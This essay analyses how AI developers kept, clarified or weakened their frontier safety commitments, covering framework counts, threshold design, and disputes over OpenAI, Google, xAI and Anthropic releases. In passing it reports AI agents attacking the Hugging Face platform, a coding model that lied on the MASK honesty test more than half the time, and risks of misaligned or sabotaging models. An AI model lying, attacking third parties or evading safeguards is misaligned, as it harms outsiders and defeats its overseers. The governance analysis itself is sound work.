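The default is the most expensive addition, and its cost depends heavily on a company's launch schedule. Suppose a new model would earn a company $4 million a day more than its old one. A 90-day freeze would cost $360 million if the model was ready for release on 31 January, and nothing if the company had no launch planned until summer. The second company might even welcome the freeze because it would hold back the first. Majority voting protects against this, since no single company can block publication. The 90-day cap limits the possible loss to an amount a board might accept. Fixing the safety frameworks as of the September signing stops a company from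 weakening its own before the default applies, just as the 1986 base year prevented similar gaming of the CFC limits.

The risk to companies of accepting a judge is mostly legal. Duball notes that Anthropic's stock market prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. A published finding that a company missed its own industry's minimum would be valuable evidence for a plaintiff, so companies will want the finding kept confidential or given only to the board. A drafter could offer companies a short period to fix a fault before publication, as long as the auditor reports the fault even if it is fixed.

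Even with all four additions, nobody could sue to enforce the clause. Another sentence might change that: "Each company makes this promise to each of the others, in return for theirs, and intends it to bind." The exchange of promises would supply what a contract needs, but the companies' lawyers would first want to check whether agreeing to delay releases together breaks antitrust law. The companies might also avoid suing one another for fear of being sued in turn.

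The companies have so far accepted a date and an auditor of their own choosing, but not a default. Without one, a company that misses 31 January loses only some goodwill. If the drafter can win only one more concession, it should probably be the default, even a mild one.

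## Checking whether the promised standard was delivered

Once a deadline has passed, anyone following the pledge can check whether the signatory published a document, whether it did so on time, and whether the document contains what the signatory promised. Finding a document takes a few minutes per company, but judging its contents requires a close reading, and two careful readers may still disagree. The Seoul deadline passed in February 2025, so even slow companies have had plenty of time to publish.

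### Who published a framework

Checks usually start with *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The late 2025 version names twelve signatories with a safety framework and six without one. IBM and Samsung are in neither group. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices.

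Little seems to have changed since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found no framework from Mistral or Z.ai, which signed under its old name, Zhipu. The index does not cover the other four companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent check on those, and its March 2026 revision still named the same six companies.

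| Status | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published a document of another kind | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework as of June 2026 | Mistral, Z.ai | None |
| No framework as of March 2026 | Inflection AI, Technology Innovation Institute | 01.AI, MiniMax |

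A search for the words "safety framework" would miss several of these documents. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, Magic's is the AGI Readiness Policy, and Nvidia's is the Frontier AI Risk Assessment. Google signed the commitments, but its subsidiary Google DeepMind wrote the framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published a framework, but they never signed, so they don't count toward the share of signatories that delivered.

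A company may also have a framework that the public cannot read. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. The Seoul promise was to publish one, so a framework shared only with the AI Office would be better than nothing but would not fulfil that promise.

Some of the missing frameworks matter more than others. Most of Inflection's staff had already left for Microsoft when it signed, so it may have had no frontier model to set thresholds for. Z.ai and Mistral are still releasing powerful models. Both publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run their models. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026.

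In October 2026, Mistral launched a preview of Large 4, which solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set drawn from security competitions. Mistral had cybersecurity companies and state authorities attack the model to find weaknesses, and it released the weights later that month. A company can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so a threshold has to be in place before the release to affect it. If Mistral still had no published threshold when it released the weights, outsiders could not know what test result would have stopped the release.

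### Which frameworks were on time

The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver and Magic already had frameworks, the oldest from September 2023. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 published theirs in the days before the summit or as it opened. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, so Nvidia, which had joined three days before the summit, was at most a few weeks late.

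METR's count was still twelve in December. Several companies seem to have published because of the deadline, but with no default in place, no others did after it passed.

xAI is harder to classify. At the time of the summit it published a draft that covered only future models it had not begun to develop, and it promised a revised version within three months. That date passed in May 2025 without one, as The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, in July and published its finished framework on 20 August, six months after the summit.

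The finished version was more detailed in some ways. It divides making a biological or chemical weapon with AI into five steps, an approach Stelling and colleagues call the leading practice in the industry. But xAI removed specific capability thresholds from the draft that Grok 4's results on cyber tests had exceeded. In February, xAI committed to letting outside teams test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications.

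It is better to date delivery from the first version of a framework that covers a model the company already has or is building, because a framework that covers no actual model can't constrain anything. By that rule, nine of the original sixteen signatories met the deadline. xAI was six months late, although it would have been on time if its draft counted.

The checker also needs the version of the framework that was in force at the deadline. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4. Version 2.0, from October 2024, was current when the summit opened. Someone who reads only the latest version may credit or blame the company for something it wrote a year after the deadline. Saving a dated copy of each framework helps prevent this mistake.

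### How the headline figure moves

| What counts as delivery | Original 16 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Any document, including IBM's and Samsung's | 12 (75%) | 14 (70%) |
| A safety framework, leaving IBM and Samsung out of the total | 10 of 14 (71%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| A safety framework | 10 (63%) | 12 (60%) |
| A safety framework by the summit, not counting xAI's draft | 9 (56%) | 10 or 11 (50–55%), depending on Nvidia |

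A government that wanted to praise the commitments could report 75%, a critic could report 50%, and both figures would be accurate.

The fairest single figure is probably 12 out of 20, with a note that IBM and Samsung are doubtful cases. The signatories promised a framework for severe risks, and METR does not regard IBM's summary as one. Samsung's document has the right name, but METR lists it separately too. Leaving the two companies out of the total is the worst option, because it treats signatories that published the wrong document as if they had never signed.

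Sixty per cent is a poor result for companies that could write their own standard. It is no higher than the share of companies that met their net-zero pledges under SBTi's strict standard, and far below the 97% of net-zero banks that set their first targets.

### What the documents contain

A company can publish a document on time and still leave out the thresholds. In its December 2025 study, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had none. Nine frameworks gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six companies had all three elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

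The Seoul signatories promised all three. On this stricter reading, the delivery rate falls to 6 out of 20, or 30%. It would be lower today, because some of those six have since weakened their promises to stop.

The stricter reading may be slightly unfair to Nvidia. The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which a model is used, as well as by capability. Nvidia scores risks by likelihood, severity and observability, and could argue that a high enough score is a threshold. Cohere's case is weaker because its framework concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs rather than catastrophes.

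Even deciding whether a framework contains a given element can require judgement. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", and whether that counts as a condition for halting development depends on how much weight the reader gives to "may". METR does not list xAI among the companies with such conditions. Stelling and colleagues called the commitment heavily hedged but gave xAI 50% for its policy on putting development on hold, the joint highest score.

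### The parts of a usable threshold

A capability threshold is usable if an outsider can tell from it what the company must do and when. It must therefore specify a measurable trigger, a test, a safeguard and a decision-maker.

The trigger has to specify the ability, who would use it, and the baseline for comparison. For biological weapons, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy describes the user as someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors", which could describe a lone graduate or a well-funded gang. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Meta's critical threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack.

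The choice of baseline can decide whether a company has to act. In an invented example, novices complete 10% of the steps in a weapons test with the tools of 2021, 30% with a rival's current model and 40% with a company's new one. If the company has to act when its model adds 20 percentage points, it must act under a fixed 2021 baseline, where the model adds 30 points, but not under a moving baseline that includes the rival's model, where it adds 10. With a moving baseline, each company's release also makes it easier for the next company to stay below its threshold.

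A threshold also needs a named test, a score that counts as crossing it, and a testing schedule. Otherwise a model can cross the threshold without anyone noticing. Naver commits to testing every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies make little or no commitment to a regular schedule, and Stelling and colleagues scored each of them 10% or less on this point.

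The company should describe the safeguard before it is needed. "Strong protections" is too loose, because the company can later decide that whatever it has is strong. A measurable standard would be, for instance, that attackers get past the model's refusals in fewer than 1% of attempts.

Finally, the framework has to name who decides that a model has crossed the threshold and who can overrule that decision, so that someone can be held responsible for a failure to act.

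The EU's code of practice adds a useful requirement that a company define at least one level of risk that its model has not yet reached. Otherwise, once the model has exceeded every defined level, the company has no threshold left to serve as a warning.

### A strong and a weak example

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The thresholds below come from version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3 of Google DeepMind's, both from 2025.

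| Part | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Test | OpenAI compares its own pace with that of 2024 | The company considers its own progress at speeding up research, among other evidence, with no figure to compare it against |
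| Safeguard | A halt to further development | A level of security from a scale by the research organisation RAND, as a recommendation |
| Decision-maker | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of a safety group, with a board committee that can reverse the decision | An "appropriate governance function" |

OpenAI's trigger is stronger because an outsider with the right dates could check it. People might disagree about what counts as a generation, but they would be applying the same measure. Google DeepMind's trigger doesn't specify which historical rates it means or how much faster counts as substantial. The previous version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example, so the company was able to put a number on it.

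OpenAI's threshold has a serious fault because it triggers only after the acceleration has lasted several months. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would bring fifteen months' worth of progress before OpenAI had to stop. A company that wanted an early warning would need a second trigger at a lower rate, such as twice the 2024 pace.

Google DeepMind does better on security. It refers to a published scale, so readers can look up what protection against theft it means, and it explains why the theft of such a model would matter. OpenAI scored only 10% for defining how much security is enough.

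### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A criterion scores 0% if the company doesn't mention it and 100% if it meets the criterion to the highest standard. Writing "we may" scores lower than writing "we will".

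Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

The researchers also combined the best scores that any company achieved on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which would score 54%, three times the median. Its testing schedule would come from Anthropic, its annual outside audit from G42, and much of its security from Amazon, which wrote nearly three pages of details such as named encryption standards.

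Companies tend to promise safeguards without specifying them, which makes it harder to judge whether they delivered. Anthropic described its safeguards against misuse in detail for models at the risk level it called ASL-2, but gave only general outcomes for the more dangerous ASL-3. OpenAI listed "potential safeguards" without committing to use them. Google DeepMind listed measures that its response "may include". For the risk that people lose control of an AI system, companies mostly described research they intended to do, and the median score for safeguards was 6%.

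A promise to design a safeguard later is another open-ended commitment. The Seoul signatories promised to write a standard, and many of those that wrote one left part of it to be written later, usually with no deadline. A checker who only records whether a framework was published will miss this, so it's worth searching each framework for verbs such as "develop" and "explore" and recording what is still missing.

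The scores have several limits:

- They measure documents and not conduct. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's test results, although it had committed to share such results. A company with careful engineers and a thin document would score badly.
- They reward a commitment for being there, not for being good. A threshold set far too high can score as well as a sensible one.
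- The benchmark is demanding. Nuclear operators and airlines have had decades to develop their methods, and the researchers describe their criteria as aspirational.
- Scoring takes judgement. AI Lab Watch, another project that rates developers, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, although it also looked at practices outside the frameworks. SaferAI itself helped G42 to write the framework that came third, which it discloses.

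The 18% figure is also not a delivery rate, because companies could lose marks for lacking an internal audit department or a chief risk officer, neither of which the Seoul text required. A company could therefore keep every Seoul promise and still lose marks. The threshold scores bear most directly on Seoul. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored highest on thresholds stated in words, with 50% each. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on thresholds stated in numbers.

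### "The science isn't ready"

Developers say that nobody yet knows enough to write precise thresholds. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they leave room for different models while the understanding of frontier risk is "nascent and evolving". Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for misaligned models exploratory and attaches no level of acceptable risk to them. Cohere leaves out the risk of AI acting autonomously because it considers the research on that risk methodologically immature.

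One can test this reply against what other developers managed at the same time, with the same science. The reply is believable for anything that no company has done. No company scored above 10% on measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, and none stated what probability of a catastrophe it would accept. xAI and OpenAI do define catastrophic harm in numbers. xAI sets it at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The dollar thresholds differ by a factor of more than a hundred, which suggests that the companies had little science to guide their choice.

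The reply is much weaker where a competitor has already taken the step in question. A company doesn't need better biology to set a date for its next round of tests or to hire an auditor. Naver's framework gives the final decision to the board or its risk committee, and Anthropic's lets staff report violations anonymously. The scores fit this division between steps that depend on the science and steps that don't. For governance, the best combined practice scores 55 percentage points above the median, at 75% against 20%. For analysing risks, which depends most on the science, the gap is 22 points, because the best combined practice reaches only 39%.

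One weakness of the comparison with competitors is that, on 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers. Such a company may never build a model dangerous enough to test its promise, so it can more easily promise more. G42's audit clause shows that a company can write one, but not that OpenAI would keep to it in the week before a launch. Numbers can also mislead, because a passing score on a poor test may give readers false confidence, whereas they would at least have questioned a vague sentence.

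A developer that can't yet give a precise threshold can still commit to when it will give one. Magic described its thresholds as illustrative, but it also committed to developing detailed tests, with advice from experts, before it deployed frontier coding models. A checker can therefore watch for that deployment and ask to see the tests when it happens.

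## Judging whether a threshold is applied, clarified or weakened

A published threshold first constrains a company when the company wants to release a model near the limit. It can then apply the text, argue that the text doesn't cover this model, or rewrite the text. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three disputes about whether a company's text covered its model. She writes for The Midas Project, the watchdog group that published analyses of all three, so she is a party to the argument, but she also gives each company's reply.

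### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed condition

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classified as "High" in cybersecurity. Critics read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring such a model to have safeguards against misalignment, in case it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

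OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards to apply only if the model could also act on its own over long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. The report mentions the difficulty, so OpenAI evidently saw it before the release and could have amended the framework then.

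OpenAI's reading also has a practical problem. The company says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy, so safeguards that depend on such a finding may never take effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) instead required the company to "act as though the model has surpassed" a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. Under that rule, OpenAI's safeguards would have taken effect because it lacked a good test.

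Neither company lets an outsider decide what its text means. Anthropic's chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would resolve any unintentional ambiguity in it, and the company would aim to fix the wording in the next version.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the duty to re-evaluate

Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard reasoning problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

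When The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson answered that the updated Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. After a further question, the spokesperson added that Google had run more safety evaluations and that their results supported the launch. Seven days later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, and that users had an unannounced frontier model for that week.

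Google's first answer is irrelevant because the duty depends on how much performance improved, whichever model produced the improvement. A gain of 53 percentage points is hard to call immaterial. Google could more plausibly have argued that abstract puzzles have little to do with weapons or hacking. The second answer may be a complete defence, because the wording Gallagher quotes requires Google to evaluate the model but not to publish the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the evaluations were thorough enough. The inference about Gemini 3.1 Pro is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

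A more exact trigger would have left less to dispute. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic called for comprehensive testing when a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last one tested that way, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute combines computing power with gains from better algorithms. Outsiders can't see that figure, but the company's staff would have less room to disagree about whether a test was due.

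### Grok Code Fast 1 and the 50% limit

xAI's finished framework, from August 2025, contained a much simpler rule. If a model lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure to lie, xAI could not deploy it. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

xAI's justification was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit didn't apply. Gallagher counters that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it works as an agent. This is the clearest breach of the three, because the rule gave a test, a score and a consequence. An exception for coding models might be reasonable if MASK says little about how they behave at work. But xAI had finished the framework only a week earlier, when it must have known that the model was coming, and it could have written the exception then.

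xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Gallagher says came in just below the limit. She calls its 49% an honesty rate, but a model that was honest 49% of the time would have failed, so the figure is presumably the rate of lying. A pass by one point doesn't prove that xAI trained the model to the test. It is still worth recording the margin as well as the result, since a developer that knows the limit can keep adjusting a model until it just passes.

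All three companies argued about scope instead of disputing a measurement. OpenAI had made the High classification itself, and neither Google nor xAI challenged a score to defend its release. A drafter who has settled on a number should therefore also state which models and modes it applies to, and what happens if nobody can run the test.

### Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4

A company that rewrites its commitment does not need to argue about what it covers. Anthropic's changes are the best documented, because it keeps the old versions of its policy online and lists what it changed.

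Anthropic (2023) based the first version on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models at a higher level needed stricter safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models of the day and ASL-3 the next level of risk. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined, comparing the process to "building the airplane while flying it", but committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3".

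Anthropic drafted this open-ended commitment, part of its safety framework, better than governments and companies drafted the Seoul commitments. It stated what the missing standard would contain, which was a definition of ASL-4 capabilities and tests that would give warning of them. The deadline depended on Anthropic's own conduct, because the definition had to exist before the company first trained an ASL-3 model. The commitment also set a default: if tests showed that a model was close to the next level of risk, Anthropic would not resume training until it had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.

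The policy also included a broader commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever safeguards fell behind. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's support for such policies, called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

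Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a changelog that goes back to the first version. Together, the changelog and the older texts show what happened to the promise about the next tier.

| Version | Wording on the next tier | Where Anthropic disclosed the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" | First version |
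| 2.0, October 2024 | "We are currently working on defining any further Capability Thresholds" | The changelog explains the new meaning of "ASL" but doesn't mention the 2023 deadline |
| 2.1, March 2025 | "We have decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" | The changelog inside the policy, but not the summary on the public updates page |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A specific list of controls for future levels is "overly rigid" | An appendix to the policy and a separate announcement |

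In version 2.0, an ASL became a set of safeguards instead of a class of models. Anthropic also promised to assess any model that crossed an ASL-3 threshold against the "forthcoming" ASL-4 thresholds before deploying it. This implied a new deadline, since Anthropic would need the ASL-4 thresholds by deployment instead of by training.

Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), explaining that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic's public updates page (2026) summarizes version 2.1 as "minor updates clarifying" which thresholds would need more than ASL-3. The summary mentions the new promise but not that Anthropic dropped the old one.

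Anthropic wrote part of the missing standard in the same version. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes and a separate one for dramatic acceleration of AI research, but it didn't define the matching safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still left the details of ASL-4 protection against weapons to "a future update". Anthropic promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it, which replaced the original commitment with a smaller one that was still open-ended.

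### Claude Opus 4 reaches the deadline

On 22 May 2025, 52 days after dropping the promise, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards. It called the safeguards "precautionary and provisional" because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. It also said it had ruled out any need for ASL-4.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that Anthropic had released an ASL-3 model without keeping its promise to define ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to its October 2024 revision. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the 2023 promise had also covered warning-sign tests, which the policy still lacked.

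Anthropic delivered the capabilities but not the tests, about half of what it promised in the 2023 text. It broke no promise on this point under the policy in force on the day of release, because it had already removed the deadline. A tracker should record both results. The date of the change also matters. The spokesperson cited a revision seven months before the release, but according to the changelog, Anthropic decided to drop the promise in March 2025, less than two months before the release.

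The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Obsolete later clarified that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the version history, discussed the change. Anyone who compared the documents could find the change, but someone who relied on the summary would not have known to look.

Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May, eight days before announcing that it had met the standard. The old text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it covered, while the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded one. That may be right, but the change still loosened the standard.

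### Version 3.0 drops the pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Earlier versions had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

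Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections as its own commitment, but security strong enough to stop theft by most governments became a recommendation to the industry.

In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused and careless ones did not, the careless ones would set the pace. In an announcement the same day, Anthropic (2026) added that the highest tiers might be impossible for one company to reach, and that the federal government had not acted on AI safety as Anthropic had hoped. For the first of these points, it cited a RAND report that described the top level of security on RAND's scale as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

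Anthropic had also found thresholds harder to judge than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests were not enough to prove them dangerous. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out before the trial ended.

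This uncertainty mattered more because, according to Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher reports that Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) also points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though he concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself.

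Anthropic says it could have solved its problem by defining ASL-4 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy. Such a definition would be the lenient text in the earlier illustration of a signatory that sets its own bar. Withdrawing the promise was more honest than meeting it through an easy definition, though it left no ASL-4 standard.

Critics answer that the promise lapsed just as it began to constrain Anthropic. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". The best evidence for this view comes from Anthropic's updates page. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for a model that could fully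 automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to show that it had reduced the risk from models pursuing the wrong goals to an acceptable level. In version 3.0, Anthropic removed both the threshold and that obligation.

On the same day in February, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which it judged to be below the threshold. Version 3.0 also requires a Risk Report on all of Anthropic's public models every three to six months. The company would continue to publish its analysis, but it no longer had to show that the risk was acceptable.

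Competition is the weakest of Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pause, because it was foreseeable. A company that pauses always falls behind if its rivals carry on, and in 2023 Anthropic had planned to arrange its finances for a pause. Anthropic also admits in version 3.0 that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The trouble with the tests is a better reason, since Anthropic learned about it by applying the policy, but it would justify rewriting the thresholds more than dropping the pause.

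### A mixed verdict from two governance researchers

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, give the most balanced assessment. Both work at the Centre for the Governance of AI but wrote in a personal capacity. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that broke that commitment would have attracted much more scrutiny than one that now publishes a report admitting high risk and releases the model anyway.

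They became more positive after a closer reading. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain its decisions to proceed. They worried most that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

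They also point out that Anthropic reversed the starting point for its future safeguards. Under the old policy, it started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. So when nobody has good evidence about what rivals are doing, Anthropic can now go ahead with weaker safeguards, where the old policy would have kept the strong ones in place.

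Williams and Freund were less convinced by Anthropic's claim to accountability, since the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals that the company calls public but not "hard commitments". One early result is encouraging. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic finished building an internal method for finding ways past its safeguards on 6 October 2026, ahead of a 1 January 2027 deadline. The method had to match everything outsiders found through the company's bug bounty programme, which pays people to find such weaknesses.

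That goal included a date and a comparison, so it was more precise than anything Anthropic wrote about ASL-4. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and chose a goal it had "moderate confidence" of reaching. Goals that a company expects to meet can keep its staff working on safety, but they do not replace a rule about what to do when safety work falls behind.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

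Anthropic's policy has always included an exception for what rivals do, and the exception has grown. In 2023, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments. In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out measuring a model's risk against other companies' models, because a dangerous model would not become acceptable just because others were dangerous too.

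The exception became much broader in version 2.0, again in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and make the case for regulation to the US government. Because of this footnote, Williams and Freund consider every commitment in the old policy conditional in principle. They add that many people had read the pause as binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

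Version 3.0 moved the subject from a footnote to an appendix with three scenarios:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model like its own, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
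- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a comparable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These scenarios leave a large gap. Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals are a few months apart, and that one rival has weak safeguards. The first clause doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second doesn't apply because not all its competitors are careful. No competitor clause then requires a delay. Anthropic's promises are weakest in a close race with one careless developer, which is the danger it describes when it explains why it rewrote the policy.

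Anthropic also decides whether each scenario applies. It concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its best judgement. A rival with good safeguards can help by publishing evidence of them, but one careless company is enough to stop the second clause from applying for everyone.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, released in April 2026, stated more clearly that the company remained free to take measures such as pausing development in other circumstances. The current text says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even where no scenario applies. The sentence is welcome but cannot be tested, because a company can consider a pause and decide against it.

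### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its threshold for AI-driven research. Under version 2.2, a dramatic acceleration in AI progress would have required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect models from theft by states. In version 3.0, Anthropic set the trigger at a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. It changed the wording twice more, in April and July 2026. Under version 3.4, one way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate, with automation as a plausible main cause.

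METR checked how Anthropic had applied the early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Readers have to take much of this on trust because, according to METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers.

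Five days after the review, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's stock market filing, which based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, in a report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it was uncertain but did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading.

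Anthropic applied its threshold early, based on a forecast, though it could have waited for a model that clearly crossed it. But the threshold now requires less of the company, which has to pursue its planned safety projects and get outside review of any Risk Report that covers such models and has significant redactions. Protection against theft by states is only recommended. The old and new thresholds use different baselines, so it isn't certain that Anthropic would have crossed the old one. Still, it reached the closest equivalent of the old threshold nine months after removing the stricter duty attached to it.

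Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so the pause applies to releases and not to research. He describes the company's voluntary measures as first steps that it hopes to formalize over time.

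This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself. It helps outsiders less, because they have no promise to cite if the pause ends early. When Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page two days later, version 3.4 was still the newest listed, so the company had not written the pause back into its policy.

### A test for revisions

A clarification settles a case that the old text left open. A weakening permits something that the old text forbade, or removes a duty. Version 3.0 is easy to classify, because Anthropic openly said that it was giving up a unilateral commitment. The harder cases are revisions that a company presents as clarifications, especially if the old text was vague enough to support two readings. Five questions help:

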